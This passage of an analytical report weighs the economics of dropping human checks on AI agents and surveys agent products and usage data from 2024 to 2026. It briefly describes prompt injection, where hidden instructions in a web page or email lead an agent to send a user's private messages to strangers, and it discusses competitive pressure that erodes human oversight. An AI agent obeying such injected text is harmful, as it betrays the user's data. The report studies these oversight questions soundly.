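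They agreed that their dispute came down to whether large tasks can be split into smaller ones. Nobody has a general answer, but it depends partly on how much is lost when one service hands work to another. If each hand-off has a 2% chance of losing something important, a job with ten hand-offs has about an 18% chance of going wrong this way. An invoice can pass safely through ten services because it contains everything they need. Losses would be much higher for a half-formed judgement about someone else's theory, which is hard to write down in full.

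How easily a job splits into parts also affects how much work it takes to supervise. When the parts are clear, a reviewer can check each one and see where it went wrong. When they aren't, checking the result properly can take nearly as long as doing the work, so the tasks that most need a unified system also take the most human effort to check. Even so, the argument favours one system that does a whole job over many that do pieces of it, and a whole job can still have an end, as Ngo's long and indivisible essay did when he published it.

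### When dropping the check pays

Neither Gwern nor Ngo estimates how much buyers would save by removing the person. A simple rule gives a first answer. Let s be the probability that an agent succeeds, L the loss from a failure that nobody catches, v the time a check takes and w the hourly wage of the person who does it. Without the check, the firm expects to lose (1 − s) × L on each job. With the check, it pays v × w and, if the check catches every failure, loses nothing further. Dropping the check pays when

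(1 − s) × L < v × w.

A 15-minute human check at $60 an hour costs $15. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, letting it act without the check saves money only when a failure costs less than $300, because 5% of $300 is $15. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the limit is $75. A bad reply to a routine complaint could cost less than $75, while a bad freight booking would often cost more than $300. These success rates are invented for illustration, and measured rates fall as tasks get longer.

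The most important assumption is that the check catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction c, it prevents a loss of c × (1 − s) × L, and the firm should drop the check sooner.

| Success rate | Break-even loss if the check catches every failure | Break-even loss if it catches one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $75 | $225 |
| 95% | $300 | $900 |
| 99% | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| 99.9% | $15,000 | $45,000 |

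A poor check is worth less, so bored reviewers strengthen the financial case for having no reviewers, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep people in charge. The rule also ignores the errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose an agent gets 99% of 10,000 jobs right. A reviewer who catches half of the 100 failures prevents 50, but if the same reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 good results, that adds 99 new failures. The firm would then do better without the reviewer even if the review cost nothing, as happened with human chess players who checked a computer's moves.

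If a customer might go elsewhere while a quote waits in someone's inbox, the expected cost of that delay should be added to the wage on the right-hand side of the rule. An expected delay cost of $30 would raise the break-even loss at 95% success from $300 to $900.

Rare disasters strengthen the case for keeping the check. If 999 out of every 1,000 failures cost $20 and the last one costs $1 million, the average failure costs about $1,020. At 95% success, an unchecked job then has an expected loss of $51, more than three times the cost of the check. But a firm could process thousands of jobs before it saw the expensive failure, and until then, judging by its records, the check would look like a waste of money. The rule also assumes that the firm cares only about average losses, but a single loss of $1 million could bankrupt a small firm.

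The firm may not bear the whole loss either. If customers or third parties absorb nine-tenths of it, a firm that counts only its own losses will accept failures ten times as costly as it would if it bore the full loss. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, reports on a paper about the economics of artificial general intelligence that proposes liability rules to make firms pay for these rare, large harms. The paper also calls for heavy investment in ways to verify what agents do, so that verification keeps pace with their abilities.

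Better verification would lower the break-even loss by reducing v. If software summarised an agent's work well enough to cut the check from 15 minutes to three, the check would cost $3 and the break-even loss at 95% success would fall from $300 to $60. If the agent's success rate also rose to 99%, the break-even loss would return to $300. More reliable agents therefore gain autonomy only if failures become rarer faster than checks become cheaper.

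A firm can supervise agents on some tasks and not others. For example, it can let an agent send the $50 refunds and hold the $5,000 ones for approval. It can also keep every check and still save a lot of time, as in the office where the report took 16 minutes instead of 60. Buyers will pay for agents in both cases, but they will pay for unsupervised agents only where mistakes cost little, are rare or are hard for a reviewer to spot.

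### Two model economies

The largest published estimate of the value of autonomy comes from Sytsma (2025), *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND that simulates a whole economy from 2025 to 2045 under two extreme scenarios. In "Tool World", AI helps people but can't work alone, and it makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers entirely, and each system does the work of one to ten people. Firms create more agents by buying computing hardware, and starting at some point between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents also grows faster than the amount of hardware.

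The two worlds start with the same population, capital and technology. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The economy grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% without any contribution from AI. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average 3.55 times as large.

A minority of runs with explosive growth pulls that last average up. Median annual growth was 2.0% in Tool World and 4.6% in Agent World, which over twenty years makes the Agent World economy only about 1.65 times as large. In around 2% of runs Tool World came out slightly ahead, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The number of agents that a given amount of hardware could support mattered most.

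Much of the gap follows from the assumptions. The size of the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition, and Agent World removes the limit. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want, that displaced workers cause no disruption and that an agent is a perfect substitute for a person. He acknowledges that studies of current systems find that AI and human labour complement each other, which would slow growth in Agent World considerably. He presents the two worlds as boundaries, without claiming that either will happen.

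The model leaves out the arrangement Shah had in mind, in which agents do most of the work and people approve the results, so it can't be used to estimate how much growth is lost to human checks. Only part of the 3.8-point difference in growth would remain under that arrangement. In the simulations, economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce grew only marginally faster than Tool World, and the large gains came when the share passed 90%. If this pattern is realistic, early adopters may have a smaller lead than the headline figure.

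Sytsma also calculated that the benefits the model leaves out, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the annual output of 2025 to make up for Tool World's lost growth. The figure depends on how much society dislikes risk. He considers this a fairly low threshold if the danger is human extinction. A society could therefore reasonably prefer tools. An individual firm would find it harder, because it would bear all the losses from its caution but share the safety with everyone else.

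### Whether firms that hold back lose ground

How much a firm loses by having a human check its AI's work depends on the cost of the check relative to the price of the job. A $15 check adds less than 4% to a $400 job, and many customers would pay that for a human signature. It adds more than a third to a $40 job, and a rival that skipped the check could take most of the business. If a regulator or insurer requires the signature from every firm, no firm gains by leaving it out. Gwern concedes that law and the fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but argues that "the pressure will always be there".

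Gwern's military example suggests how that pressure affects an institution that has promised to resist it. The US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that the remaining operators were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny. Officials had insisted that a human would always make the decision, but by 2019, he writes, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. This is evidence about the direction of change, from a field where losing to a rival has exceptionally severe consequences.

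High-frequency trading is the clearest commercial example, and it supports both sides. A firm can't have a person approve each trade and stay profitable. But the reader who worked in the industry said its systems are among the most autonomous in use and also very constrained in the actions they can take. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, to show why humans could not step in quickly enough. Knight needed a rescue within days, so a firm can also fall behind its competitors by restricting its software too little.

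Ngo made the corresponding claim about AI developers, expecting that someone would eventually build unified agents with unlimited goals. He thought these agents would overtake any collection of services because they had a more efficient internal structure and worked harder at improving themselves. Services improve only as fast as people tell them to, and he considered people cautious and slow. Shah doubted that the effect was large, since people aren't especially slow when they believe a technology is safe, but he conceded that the argument moved him somewhat towards Ngo's view.

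Shah suggested instead that a world with advanced services might have time to build systems that could control any new agent, much as governments control most people. When Ngo asked how likely this was, Shah said perhaps 5% and called the number completely made up. So both thought lasting worldwide restraint was unlikely. Temporary restraint by a few leading developers is a much weaker requirement, which the pauses of 2026 tested.

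### How far the argument reaches

The argument best supports the shift in usage. That shift will happen if the first premise is true and buyers notice the savings, and neither Shah nor Barak denied that agents would be useful. People can use agents and still check the results, so the serious damage that failures can cause is not much of an obstacle.

The competition argument gives only conditional support for predicting the approval shift. Competition removes checks job by job, starting where failures do little harm and delays do a lot. The test for the shift counts consequential actions, which are on average the ones most worth checking, but they include a great many small refunds and routine emails. The shift could therefore happen while people still approve nearly every large transaction.

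Ngo's point about tasks that can't easily be split up supports only limited consolidation. It gives customers a reason to buy one system for a whole job, but little reason to buy the same system for every job. Separate products built on the same foundation model already get most of the benefit of shared faculties, and a firm can buy its legal agent and its accounting agent from different companies.

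None of the four premises requires standing goals. An agent can save human attention, learn by acting and undercut its rivals while doing jobs that end. Ngo suggested that standing goals could arise when a company that has automated its management gives the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Gwern thought Google Maps might already be something similar. Google constantly tests variations of the service on its users and keeps those that increase user traffic, so the service as a whole pursues an aim that isn't part of any single route request. These are reasons to think standing goals are possible, but they don't show that a firm without them would lose money.

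Displacement depends on the fourth premise more than the other shifts do. Unsupervised agents would need a cost advantage that is large enough to move whole industries and lasts longer than slower firms take to copy it. Barak's light adapter makes copying easy. For example, a freight broker losing customers to automated rivals can rent the same model and switch off the approval step within weeks.

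## Agent products launched from 2024 to 2026

Barak argued that a language model needs only a light adapter to become an agent. If so, the companies that make the models should have been adding one, and they have. Between October 2024 and December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released products that carry out jobs on a user's behalf. The launches show what each developer chose to build and what limits it set.

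The table's entries for OpenAI products since mid-2025 come mainly from the company's own posts, including *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) and *Introducing dots* (2026). Search Engine Journal gives the launch dates of Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini agent. Shivam's *AI in 2026* describes Muse and OpenAI's Agents API, which lets developers build their own agents.

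| Launched | Product | Job handed over and running time | What it can touch and where it stops to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Oct 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Any task on a computer the developer supplies; no fixed length | Whatever is on the screen, by mouse and keyboard; the developer decides when a person must confirm |
| 23 Jan 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | A web errand, such as placing an order; ends with the errand | A browser in the cloud; hands control back for log-ins and payment details |
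| 2 Feb 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | A research question; 5 to 30 minutes | Web pages and uploaded files; may ask what the user needs before starting |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code | A programming job; until the job is done | Files and commands on the user's computer; asks before edits and commands unless the user relaxes this |
| 16 May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex (cloud version) | Several programming jobs at once; up to about 30 minutes each | A copy of the user's code; the user reviews changes before adopting them |
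| 17 Jul 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Research combined with web errands; up to an hour | Its own virtual computer and connected apps; asks before purchases |
| 22 Apr 2026 | OpenAI's workspace agents | A team's repeated work, such as preparing reports; continues while staff are away | Tools the organisation allows, under permissions it sets |
| 9 Jul 2026 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Work | A project that ends in documents, slides or a web app; hours | Apps, files and public websites; pauses for missing information or confirmation |
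| 8 Sep 2026 | Meta's Muse | Personal tasks, such as sending emails and booking travel | Its own virtual machine and browser |
| 29 Sep 2026 | OpenAI's dots | Continuing responsibilities; no set end | Its own cloud computer and connected apps; asks for access and for approval of purchases |
| 29 Sep 2026 | OpenAI's Agents API | Whatever the developer builds it to do | Software, through the same interface a person would use |
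| 8 Oct 2026 | Google's Gemini agent | Personal tasks, later including phone calls | The user's apps and online services |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Duet | Briefings, draft messages and business tasks; continues while the user is away | A cloud computer and connected accounts; asks before payments, deletions and sensitive messages |

In under two years, agents went from running for the length of one web errand to running with no set end. Their authority over money grew much less. When ChatGPT agent came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that it would ask before making online purchases and refuse banking tasks. More than a year later, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), Duet needs approval for each payment and will not move money between bank accounts even if the user approves.

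### Deep research, a bounded agent

A homeowner can ask deep research which heat pumps suit old houses, answer a question or two about her budget and leave it running. The model searches the web, opens pages, follows up on what it finds and writes a report with citations. It chooses these steps itself, but it stops after writing the report and changes nothing else.

Deep research therefore combines high autonomy with low stakes. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at level 1 and deep research at levels 3 to 5 on the scale that grades autonomy by the user's role, although both can be modes of the same product. Like the assistant that reported on battery prices, deep research by itself counts only towards the usage shift.

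OpenAI then consolidated deep research and Operator, which could fill in forms and place orders, into ChatGPT agent. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with the development team, describes a single virtual computer on which the model could read text, operate web pages by sight and run commands.

The merger brought a new danger from prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions to the model. OpenAI warned users of ChatGPT agent about this risk. A research agent that follows such instructions might write a bad report, but an agent signed in to the user's email might send private messages to a stranger. OpenAI added confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. Most of these safeguards had been unnecessary when research and action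 were separate, which is the kind of advantage Drexler claimed for bounded services. OpenAI evidently judged that customers would benefit more from combining them.

### Codex, with approval the user can adjust

Programming suits agents unusually well because a computer can test whether new code works. *Your Robot Dev Team* describes the May 2025 version of Codex as a set of cloud agents that write code, run tests and fix bugs in parallel. OpenAI has since built Codex's technology into ChatGPT, and its developer documentation lists three permission levels for the desktop app.

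Suppose a programmer asks for a fix to a shop's checkout page, and the model edits files in the project folder but then needs to download code from the internet. Under the default setting, as OpenAI describes it, the model can edit the project folder freely but needs the programmer's approval to use the internet or work outside that folder. Under "Auto-review", software reviews the request instead of the programmer. Under "Full access", the model downloads the code without approval and can also edit any file on the computer. OpenAI warns that automatic review makes mistakes and that full access significantly increases the risk of lost or leaked data. The programmer must enable each of these two looser modes in the settings before it appears in the menu, and the app does not select it automatically.

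Codex clearly belongs to the usage shift. Its place in the approval shift depends on the setting, so two firms with the same subscription could get different results on the test. Automatic review is the most important of the three settings for a forecast, because actions are still checked but not by a person. It may catch more errors than a bored programmer would, but the action would still count as one that no person approved.

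Even full access leads to fewer consequential actions than it might seem to, because editing files in a project folder falls below the cut-off adopted earlier, which begins at communication with outsiders. Publishing the repaired checkout page to the live shop would count, since it changes the firm's infrastructure. A programmer could let Codex make many edits unsupervised and still approve the publication of the page.

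The Codex coding agent has no standing goal if each job ends when the tests pass. It is also weak evidence for consolidation, because firms can buy it as a specialised tool. But its underlying technology is quite general. Workspace agents, which also run on Codex, prepare reports and answer messages as well as write code.

### Dots, with a computer of their own

OpenAI introduced dots three weeks after Meta launched Muse. Each dot runs on its own cloud computer, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is shut. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that a dot can connect to over 4,000 apps. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes setting one up. At first it could access only its own virtual machine, and it requested more access when a task required it, at a pace he found natural. He could also let it operate his Mac, though only one Mac at a time.

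Dots do jobs that have no obvious end. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a "standing assignment" to watch an internet bill, in which the dot flags a price rise and looks for a better deal. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced the wider release on 2 December 2026, suggests having a dot help launch a small business and then keep looking for sales leads as the business grows.

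Of the three products, dots come closest to the standing-goals shift. The internet bill is a doubtful case because, although the goal has no end date, the user has more or less specified the task. Looking for sales leads qualifies more easily if the dot decides which markets to investigate next. A dot without an assignment also does what OpenAI calls proactive research in the user's connected apps. Dots have the most initiative in this mode but the least power to act. The Indian Express reports that they can only read, and can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser.

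No firm could yet have met the adoption test with a dot or Muse, because the test's 90-day period, counted from launch day, ends on 28 December 2026 for a dot and on 7 December for Muse. Workspace agents launched in April, so a firm that had given one an open-ended goal could have passed by late July.

Claude Duet is the better documented personal agent for the approval shift. Before a payment, a deletion or a potentially sensitive message, it shows the user a card with the proposed action, its destination and its content. Help Net Security reports that the card and a second, automated check both sit outside the model, so nothing the model reads on a web page can approve an action. The user's passwords also bypass the model. Trading securities and using someone else's account are forbidden outright. Anthropic says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks, because people learn to tap through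 requests when there are too many.

These rules would keep a person involved in most of the higher classes of consequential action. But in the lowest class, communication with outsiders, only messages that might be sensitive need approval. If an assistant sent many routine emails for each payment it made, most of its consequential actions could go unchecked even though the user approved every payment.

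Neither product is evidence of displacement. A household that compares internet providers by hand pays a little more for broadband, but unlike a firm, it has no competitors that could drive it out of business.

### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

Three products are a small sample, chosen for variety. Staufer and colleagues compiled the AI Agent Index, which covers 30 systems available on 31 December 2025. They began with 95 candidates and kept those that met four criteria for agency, including being able to change things in the outside world and work towards a broadly stated goal. Each system also had to attract substantial public interest, come from a company worth at least $1 billion, or have a developer prominent enough to belong to certain industry bodies or safety agreements. It also had to be a public product that could do general-purpose tasks without specialist setup.

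Under these rules, the Index covers prominent general agents well, but it is a poor guide to how common agents are among AI products. It leaves out specialised tools, so it can't show whether general agents are replacing them. The researchers also relied on public documents and didn't test the systems, apart from some demonstrations.

The five browser agents had the highest autonomy, at levels 4 and 5. Once a user started a task, Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, carried on with little chance for the user to intervene. Most of the browser agents stopped for risky steps such as log-ins or payments. Chat assistants worked at levels 1 to 3 in their ordinary mode, in which they complete one set of actions and wait for the next instruction.

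An employee designs a business agent at autonomy level 1 or 2, choosing what will trigger it and what it may do. Once running, the agent often operates at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze, which automates sales and customer records, required approval by default, but a firm could set up an agent that started whenever a record changed and worked in the background without approval. Six of the 30 systems could run in response to events with nobody involved during the task.

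Such agents may be the most likely route to the approval shift, although personal assistants attract more attention. A firm sets permissions once, and the agent then acts on every matching event. If an agent changes 200 customer records in a day, a manager who approved the design once has not supervised any of those changes in the sense the approval test requires. However, Breeze works mainly inside a firm's own databases, and many of those actions would not be consequential.

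Of the 30 systems, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none documented, even though they run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. They may still have a stop control that isn't described in public documents. Some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, even to correct a small error such as one bad email. Five systems had a mode for watching critical actions live, and 12 offered either no monitoring of use or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit.

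The Index's coverage ends before the personal agents of 2026 were launched. Its findings on browser agents are already out of date because some of the products have changed or are no longer available.

### Merged technology, multiplying products

OpenAI discontinued Atlas, its separate web browser with a built-in agent, in August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists that product as no longer available too, and directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer jobs.

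OpenAI withdrew both products but kept their capabilities. ChatGPT Work can use a browser in the cloud, which OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes as a fallback for when a connected app can't finish the task. The browser keeps working after the user turns off her phone. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT asks by default before visiting each new site, though the user can let it check addresses itself and stop only when one looks unsafe.

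OpenAI combined some of its agent products while adding others. It merged Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT Work, which has Codex technology built in, then took over ChatGPT agent's longer jobs. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced tools for firms to design their own multi-agent workflows. Workspace agents followed in April 2026, and in July OpenAI (2026) launched Presence, which handles customer and internal requests for large firms and passes some cases to people. OpenAI released Dots and the Agents API together in September.

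According to Voorhees, OpenAI would say that users need only one dot because the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, is a strong enough generalist to make specialised agents unnecessary. Yet OpenAI's launch post offers organisations "specialist dots". Voorhees wanted several dots, if only to keep work separate from personal matters, and he got around the limit of one by moving large projects into Codex while the dot managed them. OpenAI told him it planned to allow more than one. He suspected the limit was due more to a shortage of servers than to any principle.

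At OpenAI, at least, the number of agent products is growing even as the technology behind them merges. One model and one set of tools can serve a programmer, a call centre and a household, but these customers need different permissions and different people to be responsible when something goes wrong. The growing number of products is weak evidence against consolidation, though a firm with a ChatGPT Enterprise subscription gets several of these agents for one payment. Whether it has bought one general agent or several specialised ones depends partly on how the products are labelled.

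Phone and computer makers could have the opposite effect by building one agent into the device. Google announced in May 2026 that Gemini would order food and book rides across Android apps, as Shivam reports. Apple is recruiting a manager for a general agent that it hopes to release as early as the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Apple is working on AI agent for device control*. Meanwhile, Apple has made it harder for users to give other companies' agents control of a Mac. An operating system update raised the number of steps required for ChatGPT from four to 14, according to Business Today's *Apple is developing its own AI agent to control apps*. Apple calls the change a security measure, but some AI companies see it as a restriction on competition.

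### Developers' intentions and users' trust

OpenAI had planned for agents that take the initiative well before it released dots. In 2025 it launched Pulse, a feature that prepares daily research for users without being asked. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that "most agents still need to be told what to do", according to VentureBeat. She expected the real breakthrough to come when assistants understood people's goals and helped without waiting for a prompt. OpenAI released dots about a year later, and Meta and Anthropic released similar products within weeks of that release. This is good evidence that large developers want to sell systems with something like standing goals and can supply them. It counts against any forecast that such systems will stay rare because nobody builds them.

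Launches are much weaker evidence that people will rely on the products. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026) reported that Duet began as a research preview with a waiting list. Dots ran into problems several times during their live demonstration. OpenAI has switched dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, so a large firm can have an always-on agent before anyone there has given it a task. Permission settings are also limited evidence of reliance because they show only how much freedom a developer is willing to offer. A cautious customer may use less of it, and a careless one may approve every card without reading it.

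## How much work and authority users hand to agents

Users hand over work when they give an agent a job, and authority when they let it act without asking for approval. A programmer who gives Codex a full day of bug fixes but approves every command hands over a lot of work and very little authority. Most of the data on both comes from companies that sell agents, because they can see how much text their models generate and which permission prompts users turn off.

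### Who uses Codex, and how much

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT up to 11 June 2026. They all worked for OpenAI, two as paid contractors, so they were measuring the success of their employer's product. They separated users with personal accounts, users with business accounts paid for by their organisations, and OpenAI staff. Software sorted the requests by type, so the researchers did not read them.

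| Group | Active users who used Codex within 28 days | Codex's share of all text generated on Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |

Codex accounted for more than half of the tokens used by OpenAI's business customers, although fewer than one in five people at those businesses had used it at all in a four-week period.

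A small number of heavy users explains the difference. Suppose 100 organisational users generate a million tokens. About 17 of them generate 633,000 on Codex, or roughly 36,600 each. If all 100 also use ChatGPT, they generate the other 367,000 there, or 3,670 each. A Codex user therefore generates about ten times as much text on Codex as the average user does on ChatGPT. In general, if a fraction p of users have adopted the agent and it produces a share s of all tokens,

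ratio = (s/p) / (1 − s).

For individual users the ratio is at least 20, because fewer than 1% of them account for 16.5% of the text.

Agents produce a lot of text for any job, so a Codex user probably doesn't get ten times as much out of it.

Johnston and colleagues also calculated the Codex share for each user and averaged the results, which gives light and heavy users the same weight. At firms with good data on job titles, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their text on Codex, while engineers as a group generated 88.3% of their combined text there. The two figures can differ this much because heavy users produce most of the text. For example, if seven engineers use only ChatGPT and generate 10,000 tokens each, and three use only Codex and generate 200,000 each, the average share is 30%, but Codex produces about 90% of the text. Among legal staff, the average share was 1.9% and the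 group's share was 17.6%. The per-user averages better describe how a typical employee uses AI.

The split between Codex and ChatGPT also doesn't match the split between agent work and conversation. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called at least one tool. (A turn is one request and everything the model does in response.) Treating all Codex text as agent work and all ChatGPT text as conversation therefore misclassifies some of each. A turn can also count as calling a tool after a single web search, whereas the usage test requires three calls.

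People can generate more text without getting more done. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher at the company generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but research was clearly not going 56 times faster. The Next Web criticised the Codex study for having no data on whether agents improved the quality of work or shortened the total time it took. It also noted that OpenAI was presenting agents as the next phase of the market ahead of a possible stock market listing.

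The figures for OpenAI's own staff are more useful as a guide to how fast adoption can happen. In January 2026, the company's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their text, and within another month about 75%. Few law firms could match the conditions at OpenAI, which ran training sessions during this period and whose employees have no usage limits and in many cases build the product. But the figures show that a department can switch within months when access is free and management wants it to, so a low share today is poor evidence that the share will still be low in a year.

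### Larger jobs, mostly one at a time

People also began to give Codex larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues took a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of active users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. The share who sent at least one estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

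Some of this increase could come from people using Codex more often. If one request in a hundred is an eight-hour job, a person who sends ten requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and a person who sends 30 has a 26% chance. The proportion of people who send one can therefore rise even if requests don't get larger. The estimate also doesn't show whether Codex finished the job, so a request to "build me an accounting system" counts as a very large task even if the result is useless.

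In the week before 11 June, about two-thirds of organisational users outside OpenAI never had two Codex turns running at once for more than 30 seconds. At OpenAI, 10.7% of users ran one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running together at some point. The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, or an average of about three agents running around the clock.

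Someone supervising five agents at once can't follow their work as closely as someone supervising one, and has to leave most of them alone most of the time. If other firms come to work the way OpenAI does, people will probably watch a smaller share of what agents do, even if nobody changes a permission setting.

### The heaviest users and the European figures

OpenAI's later *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex generated 64% of large customers' text in June 2026. This is close to the 63.3% in the Codex study, as expected given that the data overlap. The top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as firms in the middle of the range, up from 2.6 times in January.

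OpenAI describes this as a widening gap between leading firms and the rest. But it selects a new top tenth each month, so a firm that ran one enormous coding project in June would be in that month's group even if it wasn't in January's. OpenAI also calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value. The number of weekly Codex users in legal departments has grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold among engineers, but legal departments started with almost no users.

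In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents generated 55% of the text of its business customers in the European Union, according to TechRadar's *Le prochain chapitre de l’IA en Europe sera agentique*. The article warns that this measures the volume of text, not the share of firms using agents. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026), the sample was ChatGPT Enterprise and Business accounts up to the end of September, and "agents" meant Codex and ChatGPT Work.

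The national figures ranged from 22% in Slovenia to 85% in Lithuania. Austria was at 26% and neighbouring Hungary at 79%, but Hungarian office workers are unlikely to be three times as keen on agents as Austrian ones. Usage is uneven, with 17% of organisational users producing most of the text in June, so a few very heavy accounts could create a gap like this in a small market.

The increase is clearer among small and medium-sized firms because OpenAI counted people there. Adnkronos' *IA agentica nell'Unione Europea, crescono le PMI ma resta il divario* reports that weekly agent users grew 8.1-fold between May and early October in organisations with up to 200 users. ChatGPT Work came out midway through that period and took over jobs that people had given to ChatGPT agent, which the June study would have counted as ChatGPT. Some of the growth may therefore be existing use counted under a new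 name, though probably not most of it.

### How much freedom Claude's users allow

OpenAI's figures provide little evidence of how much authority users give agents. Anthropic measured this more directly in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The study used sessions from Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Like OpenAI, Anthropic studied its own customers, and it used Claude for most of the classifying. It has a commercial interest in showing both that people trust its agents and that they supervise them.

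One measure was turn length, the time Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The length of the longest turns fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the doubling of users between January and mid-February changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Both explanations are plausible, and both mean that the length of the longest turns depends heavily on who is using the product. Anyone who extended the autumn trend would have expected these turns to last an hour and a half by April.

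Permission settings bear more directly on the approval shift. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust. But the data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to take risks from the start, so some of the increase could reflect which users stay with the product rather than how users change with experience.

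Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. This fits with people watching the agent instead of approving each action, but it is hard to tell how closely they watch. In the other 91% of turns, the user may have read every line or not been watching at all. Few people will sit through a 40-minute turn, although watching a 45-second one takes little effort.

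Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, the average was about 16.

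When users knew the subject of the task well, each prompt led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices. An accountant who can state exactly which rules a program must follow doesn't need to check in as often, even if she has never written code. Delegation therefore depends on the user's knowledge as well as the model's, and a better model only partly removes the need for the user to know the subject.

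The API sample covers more kinds of work, though software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. Human involvement was more common on the simplest tasks, at 87%, than on the most complex, at 67%. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. When its staff checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it classified nobody as involved, but it sometimes classified a person as involved when nobody was, for example because the agent was processing a message a person had written. But later reviews by customers would raise the true figure.

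A bigger problem for the approval test is that the 73% covers every tool call, and most calls are harmless. Irreversible actions make up only 0.8% of calls, while at least 27% of calls had no person involved. The 73% is therefore consistent with a person approving every irreversible action or with all of them going ahead unsupervised. To apply the test, Anthropic would need to report human involvement for the consequential actions alone.

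### Whether users are too cautious

Anthropic concluded from its February study that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. If the gap is large, the approval shift could come quickly, because users would only have to change their settings. If users have good reasons to limit autonomy, the shift won't happen until models improve.

Anthropic gave three pieces of evidence. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when a new model came out, so the growth seemed to depend on something other than the models' ability. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas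 even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

Anthropic warns against comparing the last two numbers directly. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and the turn length is the time Claude spends. A job that takes a person five hours might take Claude 20 minutes, in which case a 20-minute turn would already use all of the model's ability. METR also tests models on tasks where nobody answers questions and a mistake harms no one. Many turns are short because the user asked for something small, such as a one-line correction that takes 45 seconds, and not because the user withheld autonomy.

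A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to stop checking an agent's work. If a check costs $15 and catches every failure, then under the break-even rule used earlier, an agent that fails half the time should work unchecked only when a failure costs less than $30.

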